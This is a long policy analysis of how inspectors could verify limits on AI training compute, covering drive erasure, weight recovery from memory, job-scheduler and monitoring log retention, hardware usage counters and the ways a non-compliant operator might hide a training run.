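Many data-center drives encrypt everything they store with a key kept inside the drive. If the drive destroys the key, all the data remain in the flash but can't be read, including the stale copies and the contents of the spare area. One of the drives that Wei and colleagues tested destroyed its key in less than a second. They warned that a faulty drive might not destroy its key, and that taking the drive apart wouldn't show whether it had.

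*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) is the current erasure standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was published in September 2025 and replaced a 2014 version. The July draft (NIST, 2025) distinguishes three levels of erasure. "Clear" protects against someone who reads the drive through its normal connection. "Purge" and "destroy" both defeat state-of-the-art laboratory recovery, but only purge may leave the drive usable. According to the draft, destroying the key to encrypted data typically takes a fraction of a second and may be the only viable option for cloud storage, since the owner of the data can't reach the physical drives. In the final version, NIST (2025) expanded the guidance on this method and replaced the details of most others with references to outside standards, such as IEEE 2883.

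These guidelines are meant to keep discarded drives from leaking secrets, so a site that follows them is also good at removing what an inspector would look for. A blank drive is no sign of guilt, because conscientious operators wipe drives whenever they reassign or discard them. An agreement could make blank drives more informative by requiring a record of each erasure. NIST's draft already includes a sample certificate, and inspectors could compare such certificates with a list of drive serial numbers from their previous visit. They would learn which drives the operator had wiped and when it said it had done so, but not what had been on them.

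Encryption also makes the notice period much more important. Overwriting a 20 TB hard disk at 250 MB per second takes about 22 hours, and a site can overwrite all its disks at once, so even three days' notice is more than enough time to wipe them. Destroying encryption keys is so quick that inspectors would have to arrive without warning to prevent it. The drives' counters would still show that someone had written a great deal of data.

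NIST notes in its draft that data erased by this method may be recoverable if a copy of the key exists elsewhere. To help inspectors, an agreement could therefore require operators to deposit their drive keys in a sealed container or split them between the parties. An operator could get around this by encrypting a checkpoint with a second, private key before saving it. The inspector would then find a large file that nobody was willing to decrypt, which the agreement could treat as a violation in itself.

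### Reading a model out of memory

Encrypting a drive doesn't protect a model's weights while the model is running, because the chips need the weights in readable form unless the hardware also encrypts its memory. Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychiatry*, built a tool that reconstructs neural networks from memory images, which are copies of everything in a computer's memory at one moment. They ran 30 models in two popular software frameworks. They copied the machine's main memory 10 to 120 seconds after testing each model, then immediately copied the graphics chip's memory. The tool first searches main memory for the objects that describe the network's structure, then follows their pointers to the weights on the chip.

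It recovered every weight of all 30 models, and the rebuilt models scored exactly as well as the originals. Recovery took between 74 seconds and about six hours. The largest model had 94.6 million weights, about one ten-thousandth as many as a trillion-weight model, and was held on a single graphics chip. To recover a frontier-scale model, an inspector would have to copy the memory of many servers at nearly the same moment and work out how the pieces fit together.

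*Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, narrows part of that gap. The team recovered 21 models of up to 8 billion weights, along with the code that ran them. They then compared each model's structure and code with a library of seven well-known models and identified the right ancestor every time, even where developers had changed up to 83% of the functions.

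Both methods need a machine that is still running. *Achieving Zen* also assumes that nobody has tampered with the memory image and that the hardware doesn't encrypt its memory, which some recent AI chips can do. An inspector could use these tools on a model in training or in service. They are useless for a run that ended last month, unless its weights are still loaded somewhere.

### What a fragment proves

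A single 4-kilobyte page of flash recovered by an inspector can hold 2,048 weights at 16 bits each. If even 5 bits of each weight are unpredictable, the page contains more than 10,000 unpredictable bits. A library of a thousand trillion-weight models has only about 2^50 positions where the page could match, so an exact match is not a coincidence. Later training would change the weights slightly and prevent an exact match, but they would probably remain similar enough to show that the models are related.

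Inspectors can identify a model from recovered weights only if they have a copy of its weights to compare, and they won't have one for a secret model. If a page of weights recovered from a drive matches no known model, it shows that an unknown model was once stored there. That model could as easily have come from a student's experiment as from a forbidden training run.

The method in *Achieving Zen* doesn't solve this problem, because it ignores the values of the weights. For example, it traced Llama 3 to Llama 2, which is correct for their code, but Meta trained the two models separately. An inspector who treated one as a modified copy of the other would be misled about how many training runs had taken place.

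Optimizer data may be better evidence of training than weights. Serving a model doesn't require the optimizer's running averages, which make up 8 of the 14 bytes per weight in a full checkpoint. The averages of squared gradients are never negative, so a page of them is a long series of small positive numbers, which an inspector might learn to recognize. Finding them would be good evidence that someone had trained a model or stored a training checkpoint, but one page can't show how large the run was.

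To prove that a run broke a ceiling, an inspector needs an estimate of its FLOP. A common rule of thumb is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × (weights used per token) × (tokens processed)

where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For a model that uses all of its trillion weights on every token, the 10^24 ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows only about 170 billion tokens. Developers normally use trillions, so a capable model of this kind almost certainly broke the limit. Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token, however. If the model uses 30 billion at a time, the ceiling allows 5.6 trillion tokens, and the finished weights could well come from a permitted run.

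A complete checkpoint can show whether a training run exceeded the compute ceiling if its metadata include the number of training steps. With 30 billion weights in use, 4 million tokens per step and 2 million steps, the total is 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the ceiling. The operator could have edited the step count. To check it, the inspector would need several checkpoints and the training data, and would have to repeat part of the run.

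Dating a checkpoint is harder still, because file timestamps come from the operator's own clocks and flash pages recovered from a dismantled drive may have no timestamp. If the model can describe events from March, someone trained it in March or later. But a short, permitted round of further training could have added that information to an older model, so this evidence dates the latest training, not necessarily the largest run.

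Even a complete, dated model from an oversized training run doesn't prove that the run took place at the site where the inspector found the model. The operator may have downloaded or bought the weights. This wouldn't matter under a ban on possessing such a model, but to enforce a limit on training, the inspector would have to use other records to connect the weights to the site's own chips.

### A violator has to keep the weights

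The final weights are the only trace of a prohibited training run that the violator has to keep, because they are what it broke the agreement to get. At least one copy must exist for as long as the violation is of any use to it. The violator can destroy logs, old checkpoints and optimizer data without losing anything it wanted from the run.

That copy doesn't have to stay at the site. Two terabytes fit on a single portable drive, and a connection of 100 gigabits per second can transfer them in under three minutes. Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the size. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) conceded that once a forbidden run has produced a model, people can copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer graphics chips, so his proposal concentrates on detecting the training run.

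Using a model is harder to hide than storing it, at least for the largest models. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights needs 2 TB of fast memory, or 25 H100s with 80 GB each, and the draft treaty would allow only 16 outside monitored facilities. At 8 bits per weight, the model needs 1 TB and would fit on 16 chips with some room to spare. A small group could therefore use it in secret, but serving millions of people would require moving the weights back into monitored data centers.

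Inspectors would then have much longer to find the weights. If the weights stay on monitored machines for a year, even inspectors who visit at random, averaging once a year, will probably come while they are there. The operator could still pass the model off as a permitted one, so inspectors would have to compare the weights in use with those of the declared model before the operator could swap the two.

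Keeping the weights inside the data center would make the search easier. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to do this, mainly so that inspectors can monitor how people use a model. A limit on outgoing data would help, because the answers a model sends to users are tiny compared with its weights. At 1 MB per second, a site could send out about a million characters of English text every second, but 2 TB of weights would take 23 days. The limit would have to apply from before the training run until the inspectors arrived. Someone would also have to guard the doors, since the limit wouldn't stop an employee from carrying out a drive.

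### Searching without exposing secrets

A thorough search of a data center's storage would reveal much more than whether a forbidden training run had taken place. The drives may also contain the weights of permitted models, training methods that competitors would pay for, customers' files and, at a government site, classified work. A dishonest inspector could carry off the weights as easily as a dishonest operator could. States that had complied with the agreement would therefore have good reason to refuse an open-ended search, so a refusal would be weak evidence of a violation.

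A program could scan the drives for large collections of weights, compare them with the declared models and give the inspector only a short list of discrepancies. The operator would have to trust that the program wasn't leaking secrets, and the inspector would have to trust that the operator's machines weren't giving the program false data.

Scher and Thiergart discuss trusted execution environments, which might satisfy both sides when they test each other's models. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that runs only code both parties have approved and shows neither of them the sensitive data. A search program could use the same approach, but they caution that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Shavit would avoid most searching by using weight snapshots, which require preparation before the training run.

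Until such tools are reliable, negotiators would probably exempt some storage from inspection, such as customers' files or classified systems. Any exemption large enough to be useful would leave room to hide a model, since a model with a trillion weights takes up only 0.002% of the storage at a site with 100 PB. Training that model would use a far larger share of the site's chip-hours, so an inspector can tolerate much larger gaps in an account of the chips' time than in an account of what is on the drives.

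## Job schedulers, monitoring systems and other software logs

Inspectors reconstructing how a site used its chips would normally start with the scheduler's records. Many large clusters use Slurm, an open-source scheduler whose accounting database records every job and how it ended.

Slurm never deletes records of jobs or machine failures unless an administrator sets a time limit, according to *slurmdbd.conf*, the database manual from its main developer, SchedMD. Amazon's hosted version has the same default and keeps the records for as long as the cluster exists, according to AWS's *defaultPurgeTimeInDays*. Some sites deliberately keep everything. In *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table?*, Nielsen (2025), who works with a cluster at the Technical University of Denmark, explained that its policy was never to purge job information, so its database went back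 years to the first job.

An operator needs only a minute to set Slurm to delete records after as little as a few hours. Slurm doesn't archive the deleted records unless someone turns archiving on, and by default it saves the archives in a folder for temporary files, which many Linux systems empty when they restart. Slurm's settings file also contains the database password, so an administrator who can read the file can usually rewrite individual records.

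Slurm normally numbers jobs in sequence, so removing one entry leaves a gap that an inspector could spot. Deleting every entry older than a week leaves no gap in the remaining records and looks like routine cleanup.

Slurm can optionally store the script that launched each job. This script is the most informative part of the record because it may name the training program, the dataset and the size of the model. Until this year, stored scripts accumulated without limit. In *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*, Nielsen (2026) welcomed settings, released in May, for purging them from the database. The settings solve a maintenance problem, but they also let an operator remove the evidence of what a job did while keeping the list of jobs intact.

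Kubernetes, which many companies use to run software across large numbers of machines, keeps much less. It records events such as a program starting or a machine failing, and deletes these records after an hour by default. A bug report for the cloud platform StarlingX, *kubernetes api-server event time to live needs to be increased*, said that an hour was too short even for debugging.

Kubernetes can also write an audit log of the commands it receives, but Tenable's *Ensure that the --audit-log-maxage argument is set to 30 or as appropriate* notes that this is off by default and recommends keeping the log for at least 30 days. A US defense configuration guide asks for the same minimum, according to Tenable's *The Kubernetes API Server audit log retention must be set*. The operator sets the number of days with an option listed in Kubernetes' *kube apiserver*. If the operator keeps the log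 for only the minimum period, an inspector who comes once a year would find at most the last month of it.

### Other records of the same run

Prometheus, a popular monitoring program, keeps its measurements of the chips for 15 days by default, but storing them for longer would cost little. Taking 20 measurements from each of 100,000 chips every 10 seconds produces roughly 13 TB a year, at about 2 bytes per measurement after compression. That is slightly less than one full checkpoint of a trillion-weight model.

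Network switches and storage servers write their own logs. A training run shows up in them as steady traffic between the chips and a burst of writing at every checkpoint. These logs often go to an ordinary Linux server. Debian, a common version of Linux, by default starts a new log file every week and keeps four old ones.

Developers usually send the training program's log to an experiment tracker, which stores and charts it. The operator may not control this copy, since Weights & Biases and similar companies host trackers on their own servers. But anyone planning a forbidden run would presumably host the tracker privately or not use one.

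Inspectors can detect changes to a code repository's history by comparing it with an earlier copy. Git, the standard system, identifies each saved version by a hash that depends on all the versions before it, so rewriting an old version changes every later identifier. The dates are less reliable because Git takes them from the developer's computer, whose clock the developer can set to any time. A repository may also show that someone wrote a training program without showing that anyone ran it at scale.

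When an operator rents its chips, the cloud provider has records that the operator can't edit. The invoice lists the type of machine and the hours charged, and tax rules generally require companies to keep invoices for years. Amazon also keeps a 90-day history of management actions, such as starting a machine, which customers can view but not alter. Providers can often tell large-scale training from inference by how a customer uses the machines, without reading the customer's data. None of this helps inspectors if a state or company owns its data center, or if the provider is complicit in the violation.

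| Record | Default retention | Who can change or delete it | Copy with another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm job records | No limit | Operator | Only if another company hosts the cluster |
| Kubernetes events | 1 hour | Operator | Only if another company hosts the cluster |
| Kubernetes audit log | Off | Operator | Only if another company hosts the cluster |
| Prometheus measurements | 15 days | Operator | Rarely |
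| Linux server logs (Debian settings) | About 4 weeks | Operator | Rarely |
| Experiment tracker | Usually until a user deletes the run | Operator or its customer | Often |
| Git history | No limit | Anyone with sufficient access | Often |
| Cloud invoices | Years | Provider | Yes, if the operator rents its chips |

When an operator owns its machines and hosts its own software, the last column is nearly empty. Its logs then fail the custody test no matter how long they last, and their value as evidence depends on how hard they are to fake.

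### Why a false log is harder to write than a deletion

Every failure during a training run leaves records in several systems. The best-known public account of such failures is Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Of these, 47 were planned, for instance to update firmware. Meta traced 72 of the other 419 to faults in the chips' memory and 35 to network switches and cables. Training speed also varied by 1 to 2% over the day, because midday heat affected how fast the chips ran.

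Someone inventing such a history has to make many records agree. If the scheduler log shows that a machine failed at 3:10 on a Tuesday morning, the monitoring data for its chips should stop then. Network traffic should drop across the whole job, and the storage servers should show thousands of machines reading the last checkpoint a few minutes later. If a technician replaced a chip, the recorded serial number should change, and the manufacturer may have a warranty claim for the old chip. Daily changes in the job's speed should fit the local weather. The logs should also match any power meter readings, and comparing the two has become a separate method.

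The number of failures a forger would have to invent depends on the size of the run. Meta's figures work out at about one unexpected interruption per 50,000 chip-hours, which matches the failure rate in StorageNewsletter's example. At that rate, a 29-day run on 100,000 H100s would have about 1,400 interruptions. A four-hour run at the draft treaty's ceiling, using 40,000 Rubin chips, would have perhaps three, and a forger could invent those in an afternoon.

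Better recovery software also shortens the gaps left by interruptions, which makes the interruptions less conspicuous. Meta's chips spent a little over 90% of the time on useful training. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reported 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 chips.

A sensible violator would keep the real history rather than invent one, and change the labels so that a forbidden run appeared as customer queries or as a string of smaller permitted runs. Every logged failure would still match the records in other systems because it really happened.

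The pattern of failures could still reveal that an operator had labelled training as inference. One broken chip usually stops a whole training job, but when a chip serving users breaks, other machines take over its queries and the rest keep running. If 20,000 chips labelled as inference stop in the same second and restart together ten minutes later, an inspector has good reason to doubt the label. Failure patterns wouldn't expose an operator that had passed off one large training run as several small ones. To detect that, the inspector would have to check whether each "new" run started from the previous one's weights.

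An operator who deletes logs avoids all the problems of forging them, and default settings will often delete logs without anyone giving an order. The difficulty of forgery therefore matters only if the operator has to produce a log.

### Existing duties to keep records

Current law does little to create that duty for training. The EU's AI Act has two retention rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or border control. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, warn against merging them into a single ten-year rule. Article 18 requires providers to keep certain documents for ten years after a system goes on the market or into service: the technical documentation, the quality-management records, the EU declaration of conformity and, where relevant, papers from outside assessors. Article 19 covers logs that the system generates automatically.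 Providers must keep those under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise.

The logs in Article 19 cover the use of a finished system. They might show which applicant a hiring program rejected, but not how many chip-hours went into training it. Neither article requires the provider to keep the weights or the exact version of the model available.

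That second gap matters for an inspector who wants to rerun some declared inference and compare the results. Ku and Siddiqui cite a census of 22 commercial models that three providers withdrew, a median of 16.4 months after release. A withdrawn model's weights may still exist, but these articles don't require the provider to prove it.

The act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how much computation and time training took. Under a voluntary code of practice, they should keep each version of that document for ten years. An inspector would get the developer's own total, without the job records behind it. The act also exempts AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes, where a government would be most likely to hide a training run.

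California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. It requires transparency and incident reports and forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million. Developers that redact a published safety document must keep the full text for five years. New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that would have required developers to keep details of their safety tests while a model was in use and for five years afterward. The state later revised the act to resemble California's law. Neither state designed its law to preserve scheduler or monitoring logs.

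Any rule based on a FLOP threshold also needs a standard way to count FLOP. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in how compute is counted could create loopholes. A duty to keep logs would therefore have to specify which jobs count toward a model's total.

### A database of everything the chips do

The most detailed plan for such records is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 17, 2026). It proposes that each AI company log every job on every chip in one database and regularly publish how it divides its computing power, in reports called verified compute allocation disclosures. The plan aims to slow AI development by capping the share of computing power that goes to "capabilities" work, meaning anything that helps make AI more capable. AI Futures Project's August sketch, *How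 to pace the US frontier*, already relied on auditors with extensive access inside the companies.

Every entry would give the chip-hours used, the type of chip and the time window. For research jobs, the company would add the owner, the code and datasets, and links to the AI agent that started the job and to any jobs or agents that the job started. For inference, it would record the user's access key, the model, the number of tokens and whether the output is later used in training. It would also keep the transcript, unless it has agreed with the customer to store nothing.

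The links would also be useful for training limits, because an auditor could use them to match up the parts of a reinforcement learning run that ran on different groups of chips. An ordinary scheduler log may not allow this.

The company would then convert the chip-hours of different chips to a common unit, sort the jobs into categories and estimate how much capacity stood idle. Dean and Larsen suggest a public report every two weeks, checked by an outside auditor. In their made-up example, 64% of the compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers and 7% is idle. The report would also list unresolved discrepancies, include an error estimate and describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category. To give false reports consequences, they would first make the disclosure part of the company's safety framework under SB 53, and later move it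 to something with real liability, such as financial filings.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says a company can cheat by misleading auditors about the computing they can see or by doing forbidden work on computing hidden from them. Dean and Larsen worry most about versions that need no outright lie, such as using another company's chips or describing capabilities research as something else. They also list deception by executives and conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about.

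Even honest companies find it difficult to separate capabilities work from other work. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider the boundary too fuzzy to define perfectly and would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up AI. A ceiling on training FLOP avoids much of this problem, because the auditor has to know whether a job trained a model and how much computation it used, but not what the researchers hoped to achieve.

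Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure, but this is an estimate for a system nobody has built. In a version posted the next day under the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote that they had published quickly and were "not very confident in any given detail."

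An error of 6% might be tolerable for their own purpose. They discuss capping capabilities work at 15%, and if the error is a share of all the company's compute, a cheating company could raise the true figure to about 21%. That would weaken the cap without making it meaningless.

A 6% error in reported chip-hours matters much more under a ceiling on individual training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025. A company with that many chips has about 570 million chip-hours in two weeks. Six percent of that is 34 million chip-hours, enough for a run of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization. A run about fifty times the draft treaty's ceiling could therefore fit within the error of a single report.

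If an operator keeps its own logs, a report every two weeks would be better than a yearly visit. The operator would have to decide what to claim within days of a run, before it knew what other evidence inspectors might find. A published total is hard to change unnoticed, but the operator could still rewrite the log entries behind it. To detect that, inspectors would need a hash commitment to the entries or something similar.

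### Keeping data long enough without exposing it

Job records are fairly harmless to store, but an inspector who doubts a job's label will want to rerun part of the job. Rerunning it requires the training data or the users' prompts, which may include medical records or classified intelligence. Baker and colleagues point out that storing such data could lead to leaks and might conflict with data protection rules. Some AI companies already promise certain customers that they won't store any of it.

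They suggest keeping the data only briefly, perhaps for days, especially when checks have found no discrepancies. This suits a system in which a verifier tests samples continuously, but it works badly with periodic visits. If an operator keeps data for a week and inspectors come once a year, they have only about a 10% chance of arriving while any data from a 29-day run still exist, and about a 2.5% chance for a two-day run.

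Storage costs too little to force the choice. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data adds on the order of 0.01% to the cost of running a model. They assume a 2 TB drive for $90, one month of storage, and a model of 70 billion weights on H100s rented at $2 an hour. Their inputs give 0.019%, which is still small. Keeping the same data for a year would add about 0.23%.

Their other options are meant to keep the evidence while reducing the exposure. Large customers could hold their own data and hand them over on request, which would also put a copy outside the operator's reach. The operator could encrypt the data and store them in the customer's own country. Customers with small amounts of data could vouch for their own use, but they might not notice if the operator had served them a smaller model than it declared. An operator could exploit this by attributing the large model's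 chip-hours to those customers and using the difference for training.

Sampling looks like the best compromise for long intervals between visits. The operator would send the verifier a hash of each batch of data, and the verifier would pick a few batches for the operator to keep, without seeing what was in them. If it picked one batch in a thousand, the operator could delete 99.9% of the sensitive data within days and keep the rest until the next visit. The verifier has to choose after the operator has finished the work and sent the hashes, because an operator that knew the choice earlier could do those batches honestly and misreport the others.

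Agreements to store nothing remain a problem under any of these schemes. In Dean and Larsen's database, a job covered by such an agreement would have a token count and an access key but no transcript, so an operator with something to hide would have a strong reason to report it as one of these jobs. Negotiators could limit the share of chip-hours that a site may report this way. To stop a site with ten thousand H100s from hiding a run of 10^24 FLOP in this category, the limit would have to be below 3% over a 90-day interval, which many companies with privacy-conscious customers would find hard to accept.

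## Usage counters in chips, drives and server controllers

Even if an operator deletes its logs, its hardware still keeps usage counts. Manufacturers build counters into chips, drives and servers to diagnose faults and settle warranty claims, and some run for the life of the part. Most hold only a running total, so an inspector needs readings from two visits and learns only how much the total rose between them.

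How long a count lasts depends on whether the part stores it in ordinary memory or in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power.

### Counters on AI chips

NVIDIA's chips provide dozens of readings, but the ones that best measure work are short-lived. A chip's energy total would show fairly well how hard it had worked, but it resets whenever the driver (the software that lets the server use the chip) reloads, according to NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_total_energy_consumption*. An administrator can reload the driver in seconds.

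The utilization reading covers at most the past second. NVIDIA defines it as the share of that time in which any program was running on the chip, so a chip can show 100% while doing far less arithmetic than it could. The reading therefore can't replace the utilization figure in estimates of training time. An optional accounting mode lists the programs that have run and how long each took, but new entries overwrite the oldest once the list is full, and an administrator can clear the list with one command.

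A few records last much longer because the board stores them in the InfoROM, a small non-volatile memory. They include lifetime counts of memory errors, which NVIDIA's standard tool can't clear on chips from the A100 generation onward. These chips can also replace faulty rows of memory with spare ones. NVIDIA's *Row Remapping* puts the limit at 512 replacements, which last for the life of the chip. A replacement takes effect only after a reset, so resetting the chip doesn't undo it.

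Memory faults are a poor measure of how long a chip has worked. Meta's figures for Llama 3 imply that memory faults interrupted training about once every 300,000 chip-hours. At that rate, ten thousand busy H100s would have about 73 such faults in 90 days, give or take 9 by chance. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would account for only two or three of them, which is well within the chance variation.

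The InfoROM also contains a "black box" with a time counter, which NVIDIA's *Device Queries* defines as the total number of seconds the chip has had its driver loaded. NVIDIA added the command for reading it fairly recently, in version 595 of its management library, according to the company's *Change Log*.

The operator controls a setting that changes what the meter measures. On Linux, the driver normally unloads when no program is using the chip, so the meter roughly tracks hours of use. Many data centers turn on "persistence mode", which keeps the driver loaded, so an idle chip gains as many hours as a busy one (2,160 in 90 days). An agreement could forbid persistence mode, but chips that serve users would still have the driver loaded all day.

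The meter is much more useful for chips that shouldn't have been running. Suppose an agreement requires an operator to switch off 5,000 of its 10,000 H100s. A run of 10^24 FLOP on those 5,000 chips would take 140 hours, and each chip's meter would advance by about that much. The meter wouldn't advance on a chip that had stayed off, and the operator couldn't attribute the added hours to customers' queries.

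It is less clear how well the meter would withstand deliberate tampering by an operator. NVIDIA's software can verify the InfoROM's checksums, short codes that reveal accidental corruption, but someone able to rewrite the data could probably compute a matching checksum too. An InfoROM can also become corrupted by accident. Huawei Cloud's *How Do I Handle the infoROM Error?* warns that corruption may affect the lasting error records, but tells customers to do nothing if their services still work. One unreadable InfoROM is therefore weak evidence of tampering, but an operator with a thousand at one site would need to explain them.

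A newer counter is more closely related to training. Chips that train a model together start and stop calculating at the same moments, so a site's power use swings sharply. Recent NVIDIA chips have a circuit that can smooth these swings. Smoothing gradually wears the circuit out, and the chip records the percentage of the circuit's life that remains. A drop in that percentage between inspections would suggest synchronized work, since an operator has less reason to use smoothing for inference. But the operator can leave the feature off and smooth the load elsewhere, such as in the power supplies. In a test by NVIDIA, power supplies with built-in energy storage cut a training job's peak demand on the grid by 30%.

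### Data written to drives

Drives keep better totals than chips. Most solid-state drives in data centers follow NVMe, a standard that gives each drive a health log with its power-on hours and the amount of data written to it. The log covers the life of the drive's controller and survives power cycles, according to Microsoft's *NVME_HEALTH_INFO_LOG*. The drive counts data in units of 512,000 bytes, as Kingston's *SMART Attribute Details* explains, so a 14 TB checkpoint adds about 27 million units across the drives that store it.

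Whether a training run stands out depends on how many drives share its writes. Suppose a site has 10,000 drives of 10 TB each, and ordinary work writes 1 TB a day to each drive, or 90 TB in 90 days. These figures are round, and real sites vary widely. If each checkpoint is 14 TB and the file system spreads the data evenly, the totals are as follows.

| Run | Data written | Added per drive | Compared with 90 days of ordinary writing |
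|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days, saving every 9.3 minutes | 195 PB | 19.5 TB | 22% |
| 90 days, saving every hour | 30 PB | 3 TB | 3.4% |
| 2 days, saving every hour | 0.67 PB | 67 GB | 0.07% |
| 4 hours, saving every hour | 0.056 PB | 5.6 GB | 0.006% |

An inspector might notice the first of these runs if the site's ordinary writing were steady, but would probably miss the others. The runs would be easier to notice if the operator sent all the checkpoints to a 1 PB file system with 100 drives, because hourly saves over 90 days would add about 300 TB to each drive, more than three times its ordinary load. An operator that anticipated the check could spread the writing out or keep most checkpoints in the servers' memory.

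An inspector can learn more from a low total of data written to drives than from a high one. If all the drives at a site received 5 PB between two visits, nobody saved 30 PB of checkpoints to them, although someone may have trained a model and saved checkpoints less often. High totals have many innocent explanations, such as new datasets or stored conversations.

Some drives also show whether someone has wiped them. The Open Compute Project's *Datacenter NVMe SSD Specification v2.5*, from a group of companies that includes Microsoft, Google, Dell and HPE, requires drives to leave the factory with a status meaning "never sanitized". Sanitizing, NVMe's term for erasing the whole drive, changes that status. The drive's logs can also record events with dates, but the drive gets the time from the server, which the operator controls.

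### Server controllers and power strips

Each server normally has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that keeps working when the server is off. Its event log records restarts, overheating, failed parts and sometimes an opened case. The log survives a restart but typically holds only a few hundred or a few thousand entries. Redfish, a widely used standard for managing servers over a network, allows the controller either to overwrite the oldest entries when the log is full or to stop adding new ones. It also provides a command to clear the log, although many controllers then record that the log was cleared.

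On a healthy server, even a small log can cover years. Meta's Llama 3 training run had fewer than one interruption for every four servers in 54 days, at eight chips per server. But a faulty fan sensor can fill a log with warnings in days, and an operator could fill one deliberately.

Power distribution units, the strips that feed electricity to the machines in a rack, often keep a running energy total. The total usually survives a power cut, but Redfish also includes a command to reset it. If no one has reset it, the total puts an upper limit on how much computing the rack can have done.

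| Record | After a driver reload | After a server restart | How an operator can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip utilization | Gone within about a second | Gone | Wait |
| Chip energy total | Starts again at zero | Starts again at zero | Reload the driver |
| Lifetime memory errors and row repairs | Kept | Kept | Replace the chip |
| Chip hour meter | Kept | Kept | Replace the chip, or perhaps rewrite the InfoROM |
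| Drive hours and data written | Kept | Kept | Replace the drive or tamper with its records |
| Controller event log | Kept | Kept | Clear it, fill it or replace the main board |
| Rack energy total | Kept | Usually kept | Reset it or replace the unit |

### Swapped parts

Replacing a part removes its whole history, and honest operators routinely replace failed parts. Inspectors therefore need a list of serial numbers from the previous visit and a rule that the operator must keep every part it takes out. Checking serial numbers on stickers isn't enough. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for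 equipment already in China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that equipment works and to examine the labels for signs of tampering. NVIDIA's chips also have a permanent serial number that software can read, so an inspector can compare it with the one on the label.

An operator could also swap parts temporarily. It might take out the drives on the inspector's list, use spares for a forbidden run, and put the originals back before the next visit. The originals' data totals would show no trace of the run, but if it lasted 29 days, their power-on hours would be about 700 lower than those of drives that had stayed in place.

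### Used Seagate drives sold as new

In January 2025, the German technology publication Heise reported that a customer had bought two supposedly new Seagate hard drives with slightly damaged casings. The standard health readings, known as SMART, showed nothing unusual. But Seagate's server drives keep an additional log called FARM, which showed 10,000 and 15,000 hours of use on the two drives. The customer ordered replacements from another dealer, and their FARM logs showed 22,000 hours, according to the drive reseller Horizon Technology.

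According to Brinkmann (2025), *How to verify Seagate hard drives running hours after used-sold-as-new scandal*, at least fifty Heise readers reported buying used drives sold as new, some from official Seagate partners. Most of the drives had run for 15,000 to 36,000 hours, and two for about 50,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *German Seagate customers say their new hard drives were actually used*. In *Seagate EXOS Drives (and possibly others) Being Mis-sold*, NAS Compares later put the number of reports at more than 200, from countries including Germany, Japan and Australia. NAS Compares suspected that many of the drives had come from miners of Chia, a cryptocurrency that takes a lot of storage to mine.

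Hofer (2025) noted in *How to check the operating time of your Seagate HDD* that Seagate denied any blame. *How Can You Tell if a Hard Drive is Used?* (2025) quotes the company as promising "a thorough investigation".

Whoever reset the drives had changed the record that buyers usually check but not the one that few buyers knew about. After the press explained the second log, fraudsters began to alter the FARM hours too, and Tom's Hardware's *Seagate hard drive controversy persists as scammers discover methods to alter reliability* suggested instead checking the hours recorded for each of the heads that read and write the disks. Inspectors would also struggle to keep a useful check secret, because governments negotiate inspection procedures with the states that will undergo them. A state hiding a training run could afford to reset counters, since fraudsters find it worthwhile just to raise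 the resale price of a hard drive.

Unlike the buyers, inspectors have an earlier reading of the counter. A drive that showed 20,000 hours in March can't plausibly show 300 in June. A forger therefore has to pick a figure between the earlier reading and the true one, and make the drive's other records match it.

On solid-state drives, the total can also be compared with erasure counts. Each erasure wears the flash slightly, and some manufacturers' logs count them. The log described in Debian's *nvme-wdc-smart-add-log* gives the highest and lowest number of erasures for any block. Writing 90 TB to a 10 TB drive fills it about nine times, so if an operator lowered only the standard total of data written, the erasure counts would be too high to match it.

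### Counters signed by the chip

A cryptographic signature could protect a reading from alteration after it leaves the chip. The chip would contain a secret key and a counter that can only go up. An inspector would send it a random number, and the chip would return its serial number, the counter's value and the random number, all signed with the key. The inspector could then use the matching public key to confirm which chip produced the reading, and check the random number to confirm that the reading wasn't a copy of an old one. The operator could still withhold the reading or destroy the chip, but either would be obvious. The counter could track arithmetic operations instead of hours, which is closer to what a FLOP ceiling limits.

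*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI chips could support verifiable reports of how much computation a developer had used. The report, based on a 2024 workshop, lists one-way counters, secure meters and tamper-proofing among the components. It says the hardware must resist physical attack, possibly by states, and that this needs more research.

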